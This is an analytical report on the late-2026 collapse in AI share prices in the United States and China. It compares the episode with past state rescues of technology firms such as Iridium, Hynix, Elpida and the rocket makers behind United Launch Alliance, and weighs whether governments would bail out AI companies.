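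The Nasdaq fell a second time on November 20, by 5.3%, which left it 18% below its record. Its companies had lost roughly $8.7 trillion in market value since October 6, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Nvidia accounted for $2.8 trillion of that, almost a third, after its share price fell by nearly half, according to LB.ua's *Акції американських технологічних компаній упали після IPO Anthropic* (2026).

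According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 amid a scandal, and the company's shares fell faster on November 20 after reports that the American securities regulator was examining possible accounting irregularities. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and the Nasdaq gained 6.7% that week.

On December 4 the index fell 2.4% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. It closed up 4.1% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). By then it had regained about a third of its losses and was about 12% below its October record.

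High interest rates and oil prices make it harder to say how much of the fall was due to AI. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had been above 5.3% in October, and war with Iran kept oil near $98 a barrel in early November. Both hurt companies with no connection to data centres. The Dow, which depends less on technology, lost 8% in the week to November 20.

It is also hard to learn much about the balance between the two countries, because their markets fell together from October. The nearest thing to a one-sided downturn came from July to early October, when Chinese technology shares fell while the Nasdaq was still rising towards its record. Three months is too short for a shortage of money to show up in the quality of a country's models.

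### Did finance, spending and revenue follow?

By December 4 only share prices had clearly fallen in both countries.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Down, with about a third of the loss regained | Down further, with a partial rebound |
| Access to finance | Much worse for neoclouds, still open to the strongest companies | Worse, with few new listings |
| Capital spending | Rising | Little evidence of cuts, but one large chipmaker's expansion is at risk |
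| Revenue | Rising, though OpenAI is behind its targets | Mixed, with growth at Alibaba |

**Finance.** Lenders worried about CoreWeave before shareholders did. By mid-October its 2032 bonds had fallen to 75 cents on the dollar, and its share price then lost another 48% in just over a month, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*. By late November its 2031 bonds yielded about 18%. Thomas reports in *CoreWeave Eyes $4.5B Loan, but Bankruptcy Odds Rise to 21%* that default insurance prices implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years.

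Yet on December 3 lenders eagerly bought the secured loan that CoreWeave had been negotiating in November. They lent $4.35 billion at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Meta's contract payments should help repay the loan, so the lenders were mostly relying on Meta to pay. If Meta's finances came into doubt, this kind of loan would presumably get expensive too.

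The strongest American companies had no trouble raising money. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion between October 29 and about November 6, a period that includes the first big fall, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Anthropic sold its $81 billion of shares the day before the second big fall. Two weeks before the sale, some prospective investors had said that a valuation of $1.5 trillion was too high, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off* reports. The company was worth more than $1.7 trillion after its first day of trading, and even on November 20 its shares closed at $88.91, above the offer price of $83.

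Listing became harder for companies in China, partly because of the regulator. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the country's largest maker of the chips that store data in phones and computers, put a 33 billion yuan share sale on hold. Four people told Reuters that the regulator had informally asked banks to slow down listings by AI and chip companies (*Exclusive-Chipmaker YMTC's IPO on hold as China tightens share sale approvals*). The frontier labs DeepSeek and Moonshot also plan to list. Chinese exchanges accepted only six new applications between July and early November, down from 242 in the first half of the year (Yicai Global, *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*, 2026). Some of that drop may be seasonal, but surely not all.

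Blocking new listings helps hold up share prices, because investors often sell old shares to pay for new ones, as some did in July to buy CXMT. But it also keeps companies from raising capital they need. The 90 billion yuan that flowed into funds on November 20 was nearly three times what YMTC had hoped to raise, but it went to people selling existing shares, so YMTC can't use it to build a factory.

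The limits on fundraising matter more for competition between states than the level of the index. In July The Straits Times suggested that keeping AI shares high could help Chinese companies raise the capital to compete with the United States. By November the government was spending heavily to support share prices while its regulator held back that fundraising. The damage so far is a delay. Two people told Reuters that YMTC would probably list in the first half of 2027.

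**Capital spending.** The four largest hyperscalers' capital spending rose to $207 billion in the third quarter, from $113 billion a year earlier. In late October Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for the year by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its own by the same amount, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft made the cut because its suppliers delivered late, so it does not indicate weaker demand.

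Plans for 2027 are larger still. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion, up from about $200 billion in 2026 (聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*). SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, about three times its 2026 figure (Finance.ua, *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*). Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' total could reach $1,163 billion and leave them about $163 billion short of cash (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

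The hyperscalers announced these plans before either of the big November falls. The plans show that managers were willing to keep building after a bad October, but not how they reacted to a worse November. The next quarterly results, early in 2027, will be a better test. In a slightly more recent forecast, from early November, Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to grow by 31% in 2027 and then shrink by 23% in 2028. Banks earn fees from this borrowing, so a bank's forecast of a decline deserves some attention.

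Microsoft showed some signs of caution. It was tightening its oversight of projects run by three smaller suppliers, Nebius, IREN and Nscale, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*. About 75% of its capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year before, leaving a smaller share for buildings that take decades to pay off. The company also offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees, so it was looking to save on staff while its construction continued.

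Local opposition could eventually stop more building than the market falls did. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses threatened about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned capacity. Both figures cover all the capacity at risk, and far less may actually be cancelled. Hinojosa has said that her moratorium would cover only new permits, and none of the new governors takes office before January. Large technology companies are also negotiating with environmental groups over a national framework for data centres, in talks due to run until February 2027.

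Customers kept paying during the market falls. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 103% at Google's. Chinese companies' results were weaker. Alibaba's revenue grew by 10% and Tencent missed forecasts, according to City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom*.

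OpenAI is the most worrying case. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, around 20% below its internal target for the quarter. RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal attributed much of the shortfall to a weak reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI may only be losing customers to other American labs. It would be more serious if other labs started missing their targets too.

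New models kept appearing in both countries. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record on an index that combines many capability tests. These companies had paid for most of the work before October, so the releases are poor evidence about the effect of the falls. Any slowdown in research would show up in the models of 2027 or later.

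### Beijing bought shares and Washington offered reassurance

The Chinese government used almost every tool it had to support share prices. State funds bought shares, insurers pledged to buy them, and regulators made it cheaper for companies to borrow for buybacks. Officials also suspended large share sales by existing shareholders, according to *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*, a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times. From October to late November, investors including the "national team" of state-backed funds put nearly 800 billion yuan, about $120 billion, into Chinese share funds. Some of this money was private, but the total was more than twice the size of the third national chip fund.

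About half of the 800 billion yuan went into funds that hold large companies from across the economy. Apart from July's purchases of the STAR50 fund, Beijing supported the stock market as a whole rather than rescuing AI companies in particular. Its reasons were domestic. AI shares make up 42% of the value of Chinese companies listed on the mainland and in Hong Kong, according to Goldman Sachs, and small investors dominate the mainland market. The government also wants households to put more of their savings into shares.

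The buying slowed the decline but did not end it. The CSI 300 fell in all but two weeks between August and late November, and was down 16% for the year when the State Council issued its statement, according to The Business Times' *China’s Cabinet stresses market support in rare statement* (2026). The statement moved technology shares more in one afternoon than the record purchases had a week earlier. Investors may have read it as a promise of much larger sums. Tao Chuan, chief economist at Guolian Minsheng Securities, told Yicai that the central bank could lend to the state funds if necessary.

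The US government responded mostly with statements. In a CNBC interview in early November, White House adviser Kevin Hassett pointed to cash-rich companies as possible rescuers and said there was no risk of a wholesale sell-off. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% three days later. On November 29, Hassett rejected comparisons with the dot-com bubble and described AI companies as "printing money", according to Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble?*. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports that description. The company's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, but it also reported an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion.

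The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had no plan to lift share prices. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said on November 16 that policymakers "do not target levels of financial markets". Barr worried that hedge funds with borrowed money might all have to sell at once, but was less concerned about direct losses on AI debt, which he considered still limited. In early December investors expected the Fed to raise interest rates again, which would make borrowing harder for companies like CoreWeave.

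Nvidia was the exception. Sen reports in *Trump Says Wall Street's 'Pretty Big Dips' on Wednesday Before Recovery* that Trump took credit for Huang's return and said that the market felt "very good about it". Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board. Whether or not he had, Trump treated Nvidia's leadership as his business but left its share price to investors.

The market falls of 2026 are not evidence that Washington would stay out of a real crash. In early December the Nasdaq was still up for the year, the largest companies could still borrow, and no big AI company had failed. The American government had little reason yet to decide what it would pay to save, although there were already proposals for public stakes in AI companies, made before any emergency.

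## What did governments do when earlier technology industries collapsed?

The United States, South Korea and Japan have had to decide what to save when a technology industry ran out of money. In four slumps between 1985 and 2012, their governments tried a trade agreement, shared research, a telephone contract, payments for underused launch pads, and loans. The sums were tiny compared with AI spending, but the decisions give some idea of what a government will pay to save and what it will let fail.

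### American memory chips, 1985 to 1987

In 1978 American companies had about 70% of the market for DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. By 1986 they had 20% and Japanese companies had about 75%, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996).

The worst year was 1985. American microcomputer shipments, which had grown fivefold between 1981 and 1984, fell by 8%. That small drop was enough to make chip prices collapse, and the memory-chip market shrank by 60%. Of the American companies that sold DRAM to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business. Mostek went bankrupt, and most of the rest switched to other kinds of chip.

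American chipmakers blamed Japanese "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. But Irwin cites a government estimate that weaker demand caused three quarters of their lost revenue in 1985, and that lost market share caused only a quarter. Japanese chipmakers also had heavy losses and layoffs. Many had close ties to a large bank, which probably helped them survive a bad year that drove their American rivals out.

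The Reagan administration started with trade policy. In the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan promised to end dumping. In a secret side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. Japan's trade ministry told chipmakers to cut output so that export prices would rise, but it could not legally force them, and many were slow to comply. In April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

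Memory prices rose too late to help the companies that had left the market. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but none of those companies came back, and a plan for a joint American producer, U.S. Memories, failed. Japanese companies reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip, and the high prices attracted new South Korean competitors. Baldwin (1994) concluded that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese firms made about 90% of the memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit, while computer makers outside Japan paid more for parts. American computer companies lobbied against the dumping rules and got them removed in 1991.

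Washington also helped fund Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. A Pentagon advisory board had warned that the industry's decline might endanger national security, and the Pentagon paid about half of Sematech's annual budget of roughly $200 million, or around $800 million over eight years. Sematech did not make or sell chips itself, so it was not a way to return American companies to the memory business.

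Economists still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared Sematech members' research spending with that of other chip companies and estimated that members had cut theirs by about $300 million a year. They considered two possible purposes for Sematech. Companies may do too little research because rivals copy the results, in which case a consortium can commit them all to doing more, and a subsidy makes sense. Or the consortium may prevent duplication. If 14 companies each planned to spend $10 million testing the same machine, they could share one test and save $130 million, and they would have good reason to do so without public money. The fall in spending fits the second explanation better.

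Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in those figures. When they added more companies and years, members still seemed to have cut research somewhat, but the estimates were very uncertain and depended on which companies and years were included. They also argued that lower research spending would not prove the subsidy unnecessary. They were certain only that many members valued Sematech, because those members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* credits Sematech with easing old friction between chipmakers and their tool suppliers.

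The American chip industry recovered, though Irwin attributes this mostly to its move from memory into microprocessors and specialised chips. Neither policy saved a company that was about to fail. Sematech looks like the better of the two. That would be consistent with Hufbauer and Jung's *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, which assessed 18 American cases and found that support for research had by far the best record, while import protection rarely produced a competitive industry.

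### Iridium, 1999 to 2000

Iridium was a satellite telephone network that Motorola and its partners built for about $5 billion. Its 66 satellites covered the whole planet, including the poles. But by the time it opened in November 1998, business travellers could use ordinary mobile phones in most of the cities they visited. Iridium's phone was the size of a brick and cost $3,000, and calls cost $6 to $30 a minute, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*. The company went bankrupt in August 1999.

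The Pentagon was already an Iridium customer, having awarded Motorola a $219 million contract for Iridium phones, pagers and airtime in April 1999, but it did not step in when Iridium failed. Iridium found no buyer and ended commercial service in March 2000, which cost the Pentagon most of what it had invested, according to Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000). The bankruptcy court let Iridium use its remaining cash to start bringing the satellites down, and Motorola had the software ready to do it.

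That autumn, a group led by Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive, bought the network for $25 million, or half a cent for every dollar it had cost. (FlightGlobal gave the price as $6.5 million.) In December the Pentagon agreed to pay the new company $72 million for two years of unlimited calls by 20,000 government users, or $150 per user per month. Options could take the total to $252 million by 2007. FlightGlobal reported that with this contract, Iridium needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break even.

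The Pentagon bought airtime on Iridium's satellites partly to meet specific military needs. The Navy needed more than twice the mobile satellite capacity it had, and special forces and rescue teams wanted secure handheld phones that worked where other satellites gave no coverage, according to the Department of Defense's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000). An archive note from the Clinton Library describes Iridium as the only low-orbit system with complete global coverage. Officials also wanted to avoid "widespread anxiety" about falling satellites, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000).

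All of these reasons also applied in March 2000, when the Pentagon let the service end. The main difference by December was the price. After the bankruptcy, the new owners did not have to recover the $5 billion spent on the satellites. They needed to cover little more than the running costs, and one military contract paid for much of that. The Pentagon saved a service it used, but the people who had paid for the satellites lost nearly everything.

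It turned out very well as a public investment. Iridium (2026) reported 2.7 million subscribers at the end of September, and the US government, still its largest customer, provided 15% of its service revenue. In June, Rocket Lab agreed to buy Iridium for about $8 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Rocket Lab Strikes $8B Cash-and-Stock Deal for Iridium*). That is 320 times what Colussy's group paid, though the owners also had to invest in the business after buying it.

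### American rockets, 1997 to 2006

In the late 1990s the Pentagon also based its plans for launching military satellites on expected commercial demand. It had meant to choose one company to build its next generation of rockets, but in November 1997 it decided to keep two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because forecasts showed enough private satellite launches to support both. The companies offered the government low prices because they assumed private customers would share the fixed cost of factories and launch pads, but fewer of those customers came than expected.

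By 2004 the programme's expected cost had risen by $13.3 billion from a baseline of $18.8 billion. GAO's *Defense Space Activities* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed $7.8 billion of the increase to the missing commercial market. The law required the Pentagon to justify a programme with an overrun that large, and the Pentagon certified that the rockets were essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative could do the job as well.

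The Pentagon then changed how it paid the companies. From 2005 each was to have two contracts, according to Chaplain's Senate testimony, *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2014). One covered rockets and the labour of building them, and the other covered "capability", which included launch-pad overheads, engineers and administrative salaries. The government had in effect taken over the fixed costs that it had expected private customers to share.

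Boeing and Lockheed announced in May 2005 that they would combine their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, objected at first because the merger would create a monopoly. The Department of Defense (2006) told the FTC that its policy was to oppose mergers that severely reduced competition, but it supported this one, arguing that the country would still have two kinds of rocket, so if one developed a fault the other could fly. The FTC accepted that these security benefits outweighed the harm and made no attempt to restore competition between the two companies. ULA began operating in December 2006.

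ULA's launches were extremely reliable, as the Pentagon had wanted, but the Pentagon had only one seller to bargain with. By 2010, officials were predicting that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate. In 2011 the Pentagon decided to let other companies compete, and in 2021 SpaceX overtook ULA in annual government launches.

Twenty years after the merger, the Pentagon is again trying to avoid depending on one launch company, but ULA is struggling as the alternative to SpaceX. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six military missions to SpaceX because ULA's new Vulcan rocket had a booster problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). In November a Vulcan carrying 40 Amazon satellites failed, the first outright loss in ULA's history, as Defense Daily's *ULA Launch Failure Sets Back U.S. Space Force's Launch Diversity Effort*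 reports.

The United States spent public money to keep a launch supplier and guarantee its access to space, but it still relied on Russia for a part it could not yet make. Lockheed's Atlas V rocket used an engine built only in Russia, and GAO was already listing this among the programme's risks in 2004.

### Memory chips in South Korea and Japan, 2001 to 2012

The memory business slumped again in 2001, and Hynix, a South Korean competitor of Samsung, nearly went bankrupt. Its creditors, some of them state-controlled banks, arranged a rescue worth 3.25 trillion won, or about $3.2 billion, according to Business Recorder (2005). The European Union examined several kinds of support for Hynix that year, including an 800 billion won loan, a $600 million export guarantee, and the banks' purchase of 1 trillion won of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares.

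Many people in the industry thought that there were too many memory factories and that a competitor should buy Hynix. Micron offered $3.4 billion for Hynix's memory business, but Hynix's board rejected the offer in May 2002. Micron, which was also losing money, then asked the US government for countervailing duties, which are tariffs meant to cancel out a foreign subsidy.

American investigators concluded that the South Korean government had steered the rescue. The government had raised the credit limits of institutions that lent to Hynix and sent representatives to creditors' meetings, according to Quimbee's *United States—Countervailing Duty Investigation on Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors (DRAMS)*. The United States imposed a duty of 44.29%, and the European Union imposed 34.8%. South Korean officials replied that the creditors, some of them foreign, had acted voluntarily,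 as eWeek's *Koreans Hit U.S. Hynix Decision* reports. South Korea won part of its case against the European duty at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It also won an initial ruling against the American duty, but the WTO's appeal body reversed that ruling in June 2005, and the duty remained in place.

Hynix lost another 1.9 trillion won in 2002 and 1 trillion won in the first three months of 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea’s Hynix Corporation*. But it survived, and by September 2011 it had 22% of the DRAM market, second only to Samsung. Now called SK Hynix, it supplies memory for Nvidia's AI chips, so the rescue gave South Korea a position in AI that nobody could have planned for in 2001.

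Japan's attempt ended differently. Its government had strongly backed the 1999 merger of NEC's and Hitachi's memory businesses into Elpida, which by 2009 was the country's only DRAM maker. Elpida lost 179 billion yen in the year to March 2009. The trade minister, Toshihiro Nikai, said a secure supply of DRAM was very important for Japan's "industry and livelihood", according to *Japan Offers $1.7 Billion Bailout for Chip Maker* (2009). The state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of Elpida's shares and joined three private banks in lending it 110 billion yen (AFP, 2012). To make such investments possible, the government had agreed to cover 80% of any losses on them, according to *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival*.

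Elpida, Japan's last DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen. The yen had risen sharply, which made Elpida's chips more expensive abroad, while DRAM prices fell and Korean and Taiwanese companies continued to compete with it. Floods in Thailand then disrupted hard-drive factories, and computer makers needed less memory, according to Associated Press' *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy* (2012). Micron, which the US government had helped survive Japanese competition in the 1980s, bought the company.

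Hynix's rescue package equalled about 20 months of losses at its 2002 rate, while Elpida's 140 billion yen would have covered a little over nine months at the rate of its worst year. South Korea's greater generosity may help explain their different outcomes, but Elpida was also unlucky with its currency and its timing, and two companies are too few to separate these causes.

### What predicted a rescue

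The table compares the cases. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of size.

| Case | Form of aid | Size | Military need | Firms left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memory chips | Price agreement and research subsidy | About $800 million for Sematech | Indirect, from fear of relying on foreign chips | Two American firms selling DRAM | No return to memory, but recovery in other chips |
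| Iridium | Service contract | $72 million, with options up to $252 million | Direct | One network under new owners | Still operating, and worth about $8 billion in 2026 |
| US rockets | Higher prices and payment of fixed costs | $7.8 billion of extra cost from the missing market | Direct | One company with two rockets | Reliable launches, then rising costs |
| Hynix | Creditor rescue and guarantees | About $3.2 billion | None obvious | Two large Korean makers | Survival, with heavy foreign duties |
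| Elpida | State share purchase and loans | About $1.5 billion | Weak | No Japanese-owned DRAM maker | Bankruptcy after less than three years |

Three conditions explain the American decisions fairly well. Washington paid to keep a supplier going when the armed forces already used what it sold, nobody else could replace it soon, and the cost was modest. Iridium met all three, but only after bankruptcy had brought the price down. The armed forces relied so heavily on the rocket makers, and would have had such difficulty replacing them soon, that the Pentagon agreed to pay several billion dollars. The armed forces could still get memory chips from Japan, an ally, and from the two remaining American sellers, so Washington paid for research and let the other companies leave the market.

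The conditions do not explain what happened in Asia. Hynix had no evident military role, and South Korea already had a larger and stronger memory maker in Samsung. The banks that rescued Hynix were its creditors, so they were also protecting their own loans. Elpida was Japan's only domestic supplier, but the minister argued for saving it on the grounds of industry and everyday life. A government that can influence banks and regards exports as a national interest may rescue a company that Washington would let fail.

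### How far AI companies fit

The US military is a small customer for American AI companies. The $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts is about 0.4% of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion of annual revenue. If the government provided 15% of that revenue, as it does of Iridium's service revenue, it would spend $7.5 billion a year. That is close to the total extra cost that the lack of a commercial market added to the rocket programme.

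A frontier lab doesn't fit the second condition well because it has substitutes. The Pentagon signed with four companies, so if one went bankrupt, the Pentagon could turn to the other three. The failure of a single lab would therefore be more like Mostek's than Iridium's. Even if a credit crisis hit every independent lab, Google would still be available. A lab would be harder to replace if its models had become part of classified systems that took years to approve, or if the surviving companies refused some kinds of military work.

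Nvidia comes closer to being a sole supplier, but it earned $65.3 billion in one quarter and does not need help. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave might well need help, but another company could take over their chips and buildings.

The comparison is weakest on cost. All the aid in the table would total less than $14 billion even if the Pentagon had used every Iridium option. CoreWeave alone owed more than three times as much in September 2026, and the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend over 50 times as much this year. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap but comes nowhere near closing it. No government in these cases replaced an entire industry's private investment.

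A government might not need to save a failing AI company. In Iridium's case, the government let the investors lose their money and then became a customer of whoever bought the equipment. Officials could similarly wait for a bankruptcy court to clear an AI company's debts, then sign a contract for computing time or continued access to a model. This would be much cheaper than saving the company beforehand, and it would not help the shareholders.

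A government rescue might preserve only what already exists. Iridium's satellites stayed useful for years with a small staff because phone service in places like the Arctic did not have to be better than a competitor's. A frontier model loses its lead within months unless its developer keeps paying for experiments and training. Memory chips are a closer parallel, since their makers also had to keep investing to stay level with rivals. Elpida received one round of help in 2009 but needed more to keep pace with Samsung. A state that wanted to keep a lab at the frontier would have to commit to funding it every year.

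State rescue could also cause disputes with other countries. The arguments over Hynix and the 1986 agreement were between allies and lasted for years. Governments could respond to subsidised AI chips much as they did to subsidised memory chips. They would find it harder to act against a subsidised chatbot, because the WTO's rules on countervailing duties cover goods, not services.

### The cases people remember

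These four episodes are well known partly because a government did something interesting, while failures that drew no rescue are easier to forget. Mostek disappeared in 1985, and the satellite-phone company Globalstar went bankrupt around the same time as Iridium. In the telecoms bust, which was far larger than any of the four, the US government let WorldCom and Global Crossing go into bankruptcy. An estimate of the chance of a state rescue based on Iridium, ULA and Hynix will therefore probably be too high.

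One way to reduce this bias is to look at every company hit by the same shock, and the memory-chip slump of 2008–09 comes close to allowing that. Hynix's main shareholders offered it another 500 billion won, according to IEEE Spectrum. The German state of Saxony planned to lend €150 million to the memory maker Qimonda, whose parent company and a Portuguese bank were to add €175 million. Taiwan planned to spend about $6 billion on its own producers, and Japan helped Elpida a few months later. Qimonda still filed for bankruptcy protection early in 2009, as did Spansion, an American memory maker.

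In that slump, governments offered help more widely than the three American conditions would predict, mostly without an obvious military reason. These offers did not reliably predict which companies would survive. Hynix recovered, but Qimonda failed almost at once and Elpida failed in 2012.

None of these cases involves China. In 2009 it had no large DRAM maker to save, and an analyst quoted by IEEE Spectrum expected a Chinese company to enter the market within five years. These cases are therefore much better evidence about Washington, Seoul and Tokyo than about Beijing, which now has far more AI and chip companies and more direct control over the banks that lend to them.

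## Would governments rescue their AI firms?

American companies and officials were arguing about public help for AI a year before markets fell in autumn 2026. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government provide "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen", according to KTVZ. She said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let companies borrow more against each project.

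Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion data centre. Lenders might offer 70% of the cost at 10% interest, so the owners would put in $3 billion and pay $700 million a year in interest. If the government promised to repay the loan if the company defaulted, lenders might offer 90% at 5%. The owners would then put in $1 billion and pay $450 million a year. But if the company failed and the site sold for $4 billion, taxpayers would owe the lenders the remaining $5 billion.

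Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). But Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that OpenAI had written to the White House in March 2025 asking for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. OpenAI was seeking to make expansion cheaper during a boom, so the letter doesn't show that it expected to need rescuing.

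David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout on November 6, saying that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed (Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025). On November 24 he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards". Many readers took this as a case for a rescue, but Sacks replied the next day that he still opposed one and did not think it would be needed (Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*). His two positions are compatible while only one company is in trouble, but they conflict if the whole industry stops investing, because then there may be no healthy competitor to take over.

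### Public stakes in a boom

President Trump has shown more interest in taking stakes in AI companies than in rescuing them. In June 2026 he said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the top AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in the form of shares, which a public fund would hold for Americans. Trump's version would be voluntary (Axios (2026), in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*). OpenAI had first proposed public stakes in 2025, but executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic (Semafor, in *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*). Sacks, by then the former AI czar, warned against nationalisation (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

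The government already owns shares in many other companies. By October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights it could later exchange for shares, and had spent about $30 billion, according to Mint. The model is the August 2025 deal with Intel, the American chipmaker, which gave the government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants and defence funding that Washington had awarded but not yet paid. Intel describes the stake as passive, with no board seat, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

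Intel's directors apparently felt they had little choice. According to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also mention the advantage of having a friend in the administration who could help Intel find customers.

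In late November 2026 Trump said he would have liked a stake in Nvidia too, but worried that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Nvidia has no large unpaid federal grants to exchange for shares, so it is unclear how a deal would work (The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*). Even after its November fall, Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion, so a 9.9% stake would cost about $300 billion in cash, ten times what the government has spent on all its stakes so far.

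A government that buys into a healthy company during a boom gets a share of the profits of a business that could raise money elsewhere, whereas in a rescue it supplies money that private investors have refused to risk, and it may well lose that money. In August 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in Nvidia, saying the company did not need financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. The Intel deal falls between the two cases, since Intel was struggling but still had other investors.

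A stake bought in a boom could still make a later rescue more likely. The government's Intel shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut their value to about $41 billion in October. Trump often boasts about the gains on those shares, so he would have a political reason to protect them.

### Who might need help?

Neoclouds and the separate companies that own individual data centres would probably need help first, because they depend most on borrowing. Hyperscalers would be among the last, because they have large reserves. Ramzanali put their combined cash and liquid assets at more than $350 billion in March 2026. Frontier labs would run out of money sooner than hyperscalers, but as Sacks pointed out, the United States has several of them, so it could lose one and still have others.

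Nvidia looks safe, though it has taken on some of its customers' risks. Its latest accounts list guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, according to Horowitz in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. In effect, Nvidia already provides some of the backstop that Friar wanted from the government. At its recent rate of profit, Nvidia would earn the maximum cost in less than two quarters, but a downturn that led lenders to call on the guarantees would also shrink its profits.

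Lenders are a separate problem because their losses could make it harder for companies outside AI to borrow. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 circular deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. Governments have usually been quicker to protect lenders than other companies. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators guaranteed all its deposits within days and without a vote in Congress. They did so even though the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system.

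### What could Washington do without Congress?

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could refuse to fund a rescue. They would find it harder to stop the administration from using powers and funds it already has, because Trump could veto a law that took those away, and overriding him would require a two-thirds majority in each house.

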